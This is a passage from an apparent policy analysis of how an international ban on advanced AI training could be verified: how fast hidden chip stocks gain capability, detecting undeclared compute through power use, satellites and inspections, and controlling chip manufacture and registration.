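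Some defenders of the controls overstate how far behind China is. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's later estimate that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

Restrictions on finished chips probably encourage substitutes, but restrictions on machines and memory hold them back by more. A ban would have to withhold chips from outsiders in any case, so its members should be strictest about machines. They would also need to act early, because a fab can keep using the machines it already has. Chinese buyers' share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of chip-stacking machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the end of that year. Export controls did not cover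 those machines.

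## How quickly would a tolerable gap become a dangerous one?

A hidden stock of chips shrinks as the chips wear out, but better algorithms let the surviving chips do more. At the most commonly quoted rate of improvement, the stock could do ten times as much after about two and a half years. A ban that leaves some chips unmonitored therefore has to slow research on algorithms or achieve its purpose before those chips become dangerous.

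### Improvement against wear

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example at threefold yearly improvement: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. For someone with a fixed set of chips, this is as good as getting more chips. Combining it with the survival formula for old devices gives:

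effective capacity after *t* years = initial capacity × a^t × e^(−t/L)

Here *a* is the yearly algorithmic improvement and *L* is the mean life of a device. If devices last six years on average, which is an assumption, threefold improvement works out as follows:

- 3 × e^(−1/6) = 2.54, the growth in capacity each year
- ln 10 ÷ ln 2.54 = about 2.5 years to grow tenfold

At 1.5-fold improvement, tenfold growth takes about 9.6 years. Wear wins only if algorithms improve by less than about 18 percent a year.

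The lifespan of the chips matters much more when progress is slow than when it is fast. If they lasted only three years on average, the time needed for tenfold growth would rise from 9.6 to 32 years at 1.5-fold improvement, but only from 2.5 to 3 years at threefold improvement.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Several well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold a year. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about threefold, based on the falling price of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold.

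Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used models' capabilities, training computation and release dates to produce a central estimate of a sixfold improvement a year, with results for different families of models ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least computation any model had used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

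Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold, though it says this guess might change from day to day. Many estimates rest on a handful of models because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. One such calculation gave an absurd 30,000-fold a year. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that some studies assume every company has equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

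| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time for a hidden stock to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 17 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 13 months |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 11 months |

The highest estimates are for catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large "teacher" model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computation. But distillation alone can't take a hidden project past the best existing model, so fast catch-up would matter much less if a ban froze legal models at a safe level. Under Plan A, legal models keep improving until the mid-2030s, so a hidden project might have much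 better teachers to learn from.

### How much progress would continue under a ban?

Part of the measured progress may come from training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from needing 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times less at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times.

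On this view, companies got much of their yearly improvement by using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. The switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gains the study measured (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and training text accounts for most of the rest. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might be just 20-fold, or 35 percent a year. At that rate, a hidden stock of computers would take about eight years to become ten times as effective.

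That is encouraging for a ban, but an evader would train at a far larger scale than 10^16 FLOP. A project near the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would already get most of the benefit of transformers. At 10^23 FLOP, the study's results imply about a 2.2-fold improvement a year, which would make a hidden stock ten times as useful in 3.6 years.

The study also extrapolates far beyond its largest experiments, which used 10^18 FLOP, a hundred thousand times less than 10^23. It did not test the effect of better training data. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A cap on the size of training runs would not stop people from preparing better data.

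A hidden project could still run small experiments. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a single H100 performs 10^18 FLOP in about 17 minutes, so one researcher could run dozens of experiments of that size in a day. Researchers disagree about whether such tests show what works at large scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines speedruns, which are contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Most of the gains in the medium-sized contest came from scaling up ideas that had worked in the small one. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. If his experience is typical, a hidden project would waste much of its limited computing power on ideas that fail.

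### AI that does the research

The formula assumes that *a* stays constant, but AI could raise it by taking over AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this research will be among the earlier kinds of intellectual labour that AI automates. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, gave a median estimate of the end of 2028 for full automation. If AI only doubled the speed of research, threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, and a hidden stock would grow tenfold in about 14 months.

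Progress could also keep accelerating. Economists' models of this describe the returns to research with a number *r*, where each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r. Better AI speeds up further progress more and more if *r* is above 1, but the acceleration dies away if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that many of them assume too low a rate of past progress, which makes *r* too small, but also leave out the contribution of larger training runs, which makes it too large. The reviewer leans against runaway growth, but gives roughly a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in a year.

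A hidden project would probably gain less from automating its research than a leading company would. The AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on, and those chips would be unavailable for experiments and training.

### Plan A's decade

Plan A aims to achieve its goals within a decade or two, before hidden chips become dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a government that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. Better chips and algorithms could also eventually make an ordinary university's hardware sufficient to train a dangerous AI. Anyone could then hide a few suitable machines, and governments that distrust each other could no longer check whether the others were keeping a deal.

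Plan A would let legal computing power grow while heavily limiting algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that new algorithms spread to hidden projects, whereas new chips in monitored data centres do not. However, Plan A also requires companies to publish how they train their models so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices, which means a hidden project would get any new algorithms without having to develop them.

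The formula gives a rough test of the decade. Suppose a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would become dangerous once its chips could do as much as the entire world stock could at the start of the ban.

- 100 ÷ 1.5 = 67-fold growth needed
- At threefold yearly improvement, this takes 4.5 years
- For it to take ten years, improvement must stay below 1.8-fold a year

A decade is therefore believable only if Plan A's limits work well, because 1.8-fold is below nearly all the central estimates of recent progress. The team says it is very uncertain about hidden projects, and it considers them much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up research.

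### Restricting research

MIRI wants to restrict research that reduces the computation AI needs. Scher and colleagues point out that if this requirement falls threefold each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor, until home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery might come with little warning.

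The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the ban harder to verify, but would allow specialised work such as self-driving cars. Because the relevant experiments can fit on one chip, enforcement would focus on the people with the skills to do them. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of these people. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

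Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The line would also be hard to draw, because an ordinary company trying to cut its computing bill could easily discover something that makes hidden chips more useful. But even imperfect restrictions would help. If better methods made hidden chips 1.5 times as effective each year instead of three times, inspectors would have nearly six years, rather than about two, before a hidden stock became ten times as effective.

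### Halting chip progress

Others would rather stop making better chips, or stop making AI chips at all. Chip factories are easier to find than ideas for better algorithms, and *Additional research for Plan A* considers a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power, which it describes as easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

How much this helps depends on what happens to research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. The table shows how long an evader's capacity would take to grow tenfold, assuming constant spending on replacements where new chips are available.

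| Chips available to the evader | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| New chips that keep improving | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| New chips no better than today's | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| No new chips | 2.5 years | 9.6 years |

Ending chip production gains less than a year if research continues at full speed, but more than six years if research slows to 1.5-fold. Combining the two policies works much better than either does alone.

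### Could superintelligence need very little hardware?

All these calculations assume that AI keeps developing along its present path. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to come from a different design. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of ideas, and that researchers are looking for them with small experimental models and publishing their findings openly. Once the right design was public, tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably train a superintelligence from scratch. Scher and colleagues share this concern, and accept that their agreement would fail if a design that needed much less computation succeeded.

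The human brain shows that general intelligence can develop without a data centre. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the brain's computing power at 10^15 operations per second, about the same as one H100. Such figures are very uncertain, but this one allows a rough estimate of what it would take to raise an artificial brain to the age of 20:

- 10^15 × 630 million seconds = 6.3×10^23 FLOP

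That is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. If the work could be sped up and divided among chips, 16 H100s could do it in about 15 months.

The obvious reply is that nobody knows how to build such a thing. Researchers have taken inspiration from the brain for decades, and the systems that succeeded still need enormous amounts of computation. Epoch AI's reviewer similarly argues that if discoveries that greatly improve AI without larger training runs were easy to find, somebody would probably have found one already. The transformer, a major advance, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, but Byrnes's scenario would require a far larger reduction.

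This is a good reason to think the discovery is unlikely in any particular year, but it is less reassuring for a ban lasting decades, especially if AI systems can join the search. A ban on large training runs could also push ambitious researchers towards designs that need little hardware, unless it restricted their research too.

### How small must the unmonitored stock be?

Nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous. The next table assumes a threshold equivalent to 50 million H100s running today's algorithms, which is the projected world stock. No company today has close to that much, so this high threshold makes a ban look easier to maintain. Dividing 50 million by the growth that the formula predicts gives the largest stock that could safely go unmonitored at the start.

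| Algorithmic progress | Length of ban | Largest safe stock, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, apart from one jump as big as the transformer | Any | 7 million |
| 1.5-fold a year | 10 years | 4.6 million |
| 1.5-fold a year | 20 years | 420,000 |
| 3-fold a year | 10 years | 4,500 |
| 3-fold a year | 20 years | Less than one |

MIRI's research restrictions are meant to keep a ban in the top row. Plan A would be in the second or third row if its limits on algorithms worked well. It could then tolerate losing 1.5 percent of today's chips, about 750,000, for ten years but not for 20. If a ban halted chip production but research continued at its usual pace, it would end up in the last two rows, where no search could find enough of the chips. If Byrnes is right, no stock of chips is small enough to be safe once the design is public, so a ban would have to prevent the design's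 discovery or keep it secret.

If danger begins at a lower level, the number of chips that can safely go missing shrinks in proportion. If it begins at 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 50 million, Plan A could lose track of only 460,000 chips for ten years at 1.5-fold improvement, which is fewer than it expects to miss. Under the MIRI draft's far stricter limit, there are already too many missing chips on the first day, and restricting research would only stop them from becoming more dangerous.

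## Can hidden machines be found by inspection and power use?

Satellite photographs can probably reveal a site with 10,000 AI chips, because that many chips need large and distinctive cooling equipment. Sixteen chips need only ordinary air conditioning, but they use as much electricity as about 20 American homes, day and night. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that electricity records could expose many sites of that size. This only works if nobody has falsified the records, so it is much more useful to a government searching its own country than to one that suspects a rival of hiding machines.

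MIRI's drafters consider 100,000 chips easy to find, 10,000 probably easy, 1,000 uncertain and fewer than 100 difficult. The table lists these judgements alongside the outward signs at each size, which come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | MIRI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large buildings, often in the news | Easy |
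| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Uncertain |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 26 kW | Nothing distinctive | Likely to be challenging |

Because large sites are easier to check, the drafters suggest that a treaty could set its deadlines by size. Sites with more than 100,000 chips might have to come under monitoring in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. But staggered deadlines would give owners of smaller sites longer to hide their chips.

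### Satellites and aircraft

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment distinguishes it from a warehouse. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A facility with 1,000 chips has no cooling towers, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

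Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit partly on a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis using public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Infrared images can help identify a data centre, which stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips never stop, whereas an office warms up and cools down. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these still show only the outside of a building, and a country can refuse overflights.

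### Electricity use at large sites

An electricity company can easily see a customer that draws 10 megawatts continuously, but such customers are not rare. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least that size, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat power use as a check on satellite images. It can reveal that an ordinary-looking building uses a surprising amount of electricity, or that an odd-looking one uses very little.

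Inspectors can learn more from how power use changes over time than from how much power is used. Chips in training all draw less power whenever they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls with every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites an experiment in which a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Inspectors would rarely get that close. Meters that they could add to an existing building and protect against tampering would probably measure a whole rack or facility, about ten times a second, and the pattern is harder to detect at that level.

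Detecting training by its power use is harder still on the public grid. Parshall added real recordings of training jobs to recordings of power lines and found that a detector could often pick out the jobs. But a detector that raises one false alarm a day on each line would raise about six million a month across the 200,000 local lines in the United States. Ordinary business meters also record only a total for each 15 minutes or hour, which hides a pulse that repeats every ten seconds or so. For now, this technique seems more useful for watching a known building than for searching a country.

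### Sixteen chips on an electricity meter

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, mainly relies on much simpler measurements, and asks whether they could reveal the largest site that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. With its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans, each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt. Cooling adds 30 to 110 percent, and the study assumes 60 percent:

- 16 chips × 1 kW × 1.6 = about 26 kW
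- An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so this is roughly 20 households

Such a site is unlikely to be in a private home. The home would use an extraordinary amount of electricity and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

Businesses are harder to rule out. Parshall estimates from a federal survey that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or 16 percent, average more than 25 kilowatts. But very few of them use power as steadily as a training site would. The usual measure of steadiness is the load factor, average power divided by peak power. A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train around the clock have one close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

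Those six are 0.8 percent of the sample. If the same share of the 943,000 buildings ran that steadily, inspectors would have about 7,500 to visit, which is manageable. The true number could be several times higher, because the sample was mostly universities and public buildings, and places such as cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night.

Electricity companies already search their records this way. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes that used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, to help them find people growing cannabis under powerful lamps. That is an average of 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what 16 H100s would use. The threshold comes from filings in a lawsuit against the utility, so the method is legally contested, at least for homes. In Washington State, the Chelan County utility watched for sustained jumps in electricity use, among other signs, and by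 March 2018 had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency operations. About 85 percent of American commercial meters are now smart meters that can record the necessary data.

Electricity records would not reveal someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a single home computer. A gaming card that draws 250 watts all day adds about a fifth to an average household's electricity use, and it draws less power than many electric heaters.

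### Worse chips are easier to find

Electricity records are more useful for detecting the substitutes for AI chips, because nearly all of these waste power. The table shows what it would take to match the raw speed of 16 H100s, excluding cooling and the rest of the computer.

| Hardware | Power |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 11 kW |
| 28-nanometre chips | 69 kW |
| 320 average gaming cards | 80 kW |
| 423 high-end FPGA cards | 80 kW |
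| 130-nanometre chips | 110 kW to 2.1 MW |

A site built from stockpiled gaming cards to avoid controls on AI chips would draw at least seven times as much power from the grid as an equivalent site using AI chips, which would make it easier to detect.

Better chips have the opposite effect. Parshall estimates that a recent liquid-cooled Nvidia system with the computing power of 16 H100s would use about 15 kilowatts, including cooling. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three more years at that rate, a system with the same computing power would use about 4 kilowatts, close to the level at which Sacramento's utility reported homes. Searching by electricity use would work much better under a ban that also stopped the development of new chips.

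### Power that no meter records

Some hidden sites might steal their electricity, so no customer's meter would show it. Utilities find such losses by energy balancing, which compares the power sent down a line with the sum of the meters on it:

unexplained power = power sent − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

Suppose a line carries 1,000 kilowatts, the meters on it add up to 934, and the wires and transformers should lose 40 as heat. The remaining 26 kilowatts are being used but not billed.

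Estimating the expected losses is the hard part, because a small error on a busy line can be as large as the theft. In China, the state grid company reportedly accepts a monthly loss of up to 7 percent in the area served by one transformer. If the normal loss were 3 percent, a site stealing 26 kilowatts would push the area over that limit only if the whole area drew less than about 650 kilowatts on average. Balancing therefore works best close to the customers, where each measuring point covers fewer of them.

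Another method is to watch for sudden changes in the unexplained power. Parshall tried this with data from the campus of Caltech, a California university. The jump from a 26-kilowatt load switching on was five to seven times as large as the typical background variation but only slightly larger than the day's biggest ordinary change, so one jump would be weak evidence. A site already running when monitoring began would not show up until it stopped or restarted.

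### Electricity theft in British Columbia

The best large-scale test of these methods was in British Columbia, Canada. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the public utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that there were around 4,000 growers at the peak, each using some 20 to 40 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 16 H100s use. BC Hydro recorded only about 430 to 590 thefts a year before it had smart meters.

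The utility then installed smart meters, analysed their data and sent investigators to suspicious addresses. It also set up an energy-balancing system on every local line, with about 9,100 measuring points, mostly on existing devices. Each line had around six points and served about 1,300 customers. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80 percent.

Energy balancing probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro began to connect the line measurements to its theft detection only in October 2014, so most of the early decline must have come from customers' meters and transformer data. The figures come from the utility itself, and an opposition politician disputed them.

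British Columbia shows that a utility can find thousands of loads the size of a small AI site within a few years. But the growers there were stealing power, which gave BC Hydro a motive to look and a discrepancy to look for. An AI developer who paid the bill would create no discrepancy. The site's steady use would appear on its own meter and might look odd, but only if a regulator had asked the utility to check.

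### Supplier and sales records

Records can show who bought chips even when nobody knows where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in its count to the company that owns them. It has located the buildings that house only 15 percent, partly because it looked only for the largest buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

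A data centre leaves evidence besides its chips, because it also needs specialised cooling, power and network equipment, and its builders may need permits. Investigators can ask suppliers for their order books and look for large unexplained payments. A smaller site leaves fewer traces, and 16 chips might appear only as two servers on an invoice. Finding them would depend on registers of purchases and resales.

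### Random inspections

Some small sites might share a larger business's electricity meter. Inspectors would have to visit to find them, because neither the meter readings nor an energy balance would distinguish them from the business. Parshall assumes that a site would go unnoticed in the records only if its host used at least five times the site's power. By that standard, about 235,000 places in the United States use enough power to hide 16 chips.

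Inspectors would not need to visit them all, because a large training run needs many sites and finding one would expose it. Suppose they visit a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts and always find any chips that are there. The chance that all *S* sites escape is (1 − *f*)^S. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/S)

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each, so *f* is 2.3 percent. That means about 5,300 visits over the two years such a run might take, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, carries out roughly 30,000 inspections a year.

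The table gives the number of inspections needed each year, with the number of sites in brackets. The last column applies when inspectors don't know how large the sites are.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,100 (13) | 8,200 (2) | 330 (1) | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,650 (131) | 1,630 (18) | 330 (1) | 6,700 |
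| 10^27 FLOP | 270 (1,313) | 180 (174) | 80 (12) | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites or bigger ones. A single site that could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only around fifty industrial plants in the country, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough electricity to hide that load, and they already report a great deal to the government. Satellites might also spot the cooling equipment.

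Parshall's figures start at ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, and the result is much less encouraging at the limit itself. Two 16-chip sites are enough for 10^24 FLOP in two years. The same formula then gives:

- 1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 77.6 percent of hosts
- 235,000 × 0.776 ÷ 2 years = about 91,000 inspections a year

That is three times what OSHA does. Random visits therefore work well against large distributed runs but poorly against the smallest run the draft prohibits.

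The counts in the table are also optimistic. If inspectors found the chips on only half of their visits to the right building, they would need about twice as many visits for runs spread over many sites. The calculation also assumes that electricity records expose every site that adds more than a fifth to its host's load. When Parshall tried a very simple test based on monthly use, it missed 17 to 26 percent of these sites, which would roughly double the number of visits again. With both problems combined, catching a 10^26 run on 16-chip sites would take about 10,000 inspections a year, and catching a 10^25 run would take nearly 100,000.

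Even the higher number is conceivable. The Spanish electricity company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. But checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for two servers. All the estimates above also cover only the United States, and other countries would need programmes of their own.

A 95 percent chance of detection might not deter everyone, either. In the standard model of an inspection, a rational owner cheats if:

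chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Someone who valued superintelligence at more than 19 times the penalty would accept a 95 percent risk of being caught. Raising the chance of detection to 99 percent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, which may be worth paying for. Inspectors would also want to find the site early, since finding it in the final month might be too late to stop someone from copying the model.

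### Challenge inspections

The MIRI draft allows routine visits to declared sites as well as challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one government has not declared but another suspects. Challenge inspections are probably the only way to find out what is inside a building that looks suspicious from above or uses an unusual amount of power.

Once inside, inspectors can count the chips and compare their identification numbers with a register. They can also compare the building's power use with what the declared chips should need, and an excess suggests undeclared chips. The power comparison is less reliable where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors, share a building. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. Portable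 sensors can detect vibration from fans and compressors, including those underground, but only at close range. Inspectors can therefore use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a region.

Governments would resist some of these visits. A list of every medium-sized data centre would include those that run classified networks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that inspections there would be politically difficult. Most data centres contain no AI chips, so many of these intrusive visits would find none.

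*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections for undeclared clusters, along with satellite images and suppliers' information, as supplementary. Inspectors need a reason to choose a building, and a careful government could hide a site well enough that they have none. But hiding a site takes extra work and usually extra people, who may reveal it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

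People who know about a hidden site can reveal it, no matter how small it is or how little power it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among its six main verification methods. These three could start almost immediately, unlike most of the technical methods.

A whistleblower programme would let employees see, in confidence, what their employer had told the inspectors. An engineer who knew of a second building could then notice it was missing from the declaration. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for their employer to keep them from speaking. Those who reported violations might receive a reward. Inspectors would interview many people with the same narrow questions and look for answers that didn't match.

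These methods work best against large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one of 287 people would report it would be 94 percent, compared with 10 percent for a team of ten. Real teams are less predictable, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, but a small team is still less likely to be reported.

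AI could shrink such teams further by taking over the engineering, but physical work is harder to eliminate. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, so 131 sites would keep one or two people busy full-time. Electricians, internet providers and the host's own maintenance staff might also notice the machines. Under MIRI's draft, governments would interview technicians who know how to build data centres, as well as AI researchers.

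Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the cooperation of the government they are investigating. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Under an agreement between the United States and China, smaller countries might have to trust that the two were watching each other.

### Could searching for hidden sites carry a ban?

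In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification system could depend on finding secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little for electricity use to be a helpful clue, and that a government could hide many such sites and link them for one training run.

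Parshall's study shows that electricity records can reveal sites that draw far less than 6 megawatts if someone examines individual meters. But Parshall studies a private developer in a country whose government wants to find the site and can trust the meters. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, consider a government that is itself cheating, and that may control the electricity company and could supply false records. They accept that focusing on data centres might be enough to enforce a domestic law.

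Electricity that never passes through the public grid is another large gap. Parshall leaves it out of the study, and a government could easily build its own power supply. Satellite images might still show a large generator or its cooling equipment, but not what it was for.

For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it. A site with 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day. The 300,000 chips that Plan A might have failed to find would fill between three and thirty sites in this size range.

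A ban could reasonably rely on searches to stop companies and private groups from running large sites in a cooperative country. Against a hostile government, searches would mostly make cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to leak. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory, because only a few companies make them, and use searches for data centres as a second check.

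## What controls on sale, ownership and manufacture would a ban need?

A ban can't rely on finding hidden machines, so it would also need to control how people make, sell and keep chips. These controls range from rules for a small number of factories to more intrusive rules for anyone who buys a phone or a games console. Factory controls should work well on future AI chips. Chips that people already own would need harsher measures, and similar schemes for guns suggest that these measures would miss many of the chips.

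### Inspecting factories

Under the MIRI draft, an international technical body would monitor every stage of AI chip production, from memory and processors to final assembly. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling a machine would need the consent of an executive council led by the United States and China. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined the agreement, built factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer. The council could also cap yearly output to prevent stockpiling.

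Inspectors would have to account for every working chip. Suppose a factory processes 5,000 wafers with room for 140 processors each, and reports that 60 percent of them work when the true figure is 63 percent:

- 5,000 × 140 = 700,000 processors
- 700,000 × 0.03 = 21,000 working processors recorded as defective

Counting the memory would help to catch this. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the cheat would also have to divert 105,000 stacks. But the accounts would need to be very accurate. The world's stock of AI chips probably grew by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Missing 1 percent of that growth would mean missing 300,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Plan A would have expected to miss from all the chips sold by the end of 2025.

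The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain missile factories and X-ray some of them. Checking for chips would be harder, because one person can carry a case of them, while a missile fills a lorry.

The members of the executive council would fund the technical body's regular budget. The cost would probably be small compared with the chip industry's revenue. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year. Manufacturers could lose far more than that if the council capped their sales.

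Older factories, many of which make chips for cars and appliances, would remain a problem because a large one could produce in one day the 320 wafers needed to match 16 H100s. To catch such an order, inspectors would have to review the chip designs that ordinary customers send to these factories. The draft leaves the definition of a relevant factory to a later annex.

### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11 production

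The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, since 2012. Researchers later used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. Undercover investigators from a campaign group found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

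Factories made nearly 400,000 tonnes a year at the peak in the 1980s, so the rise in emissions was only about 3 percent of peak output. Illegal production must have been larger than the rise in emissions, because foam traps the gas for years. Even so, most countries seem to have complied, and evidence outside any single government's control exposed the cheating.

The comparison with chips fails in two ways. CFC-11 drifts across borders, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but a chip factory or data centre releases nothing so distinctive. Detection also took more than five years, which was tolerable for damage that builds up slowly. A hidden site with 10,000 AI chips could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day.

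### Registering every AI chip

A register would record where each chip is once it leaves the factory. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to list every group of chips above the registration limit, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. They would then update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

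Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. This would make it much harder for an owner to hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped.

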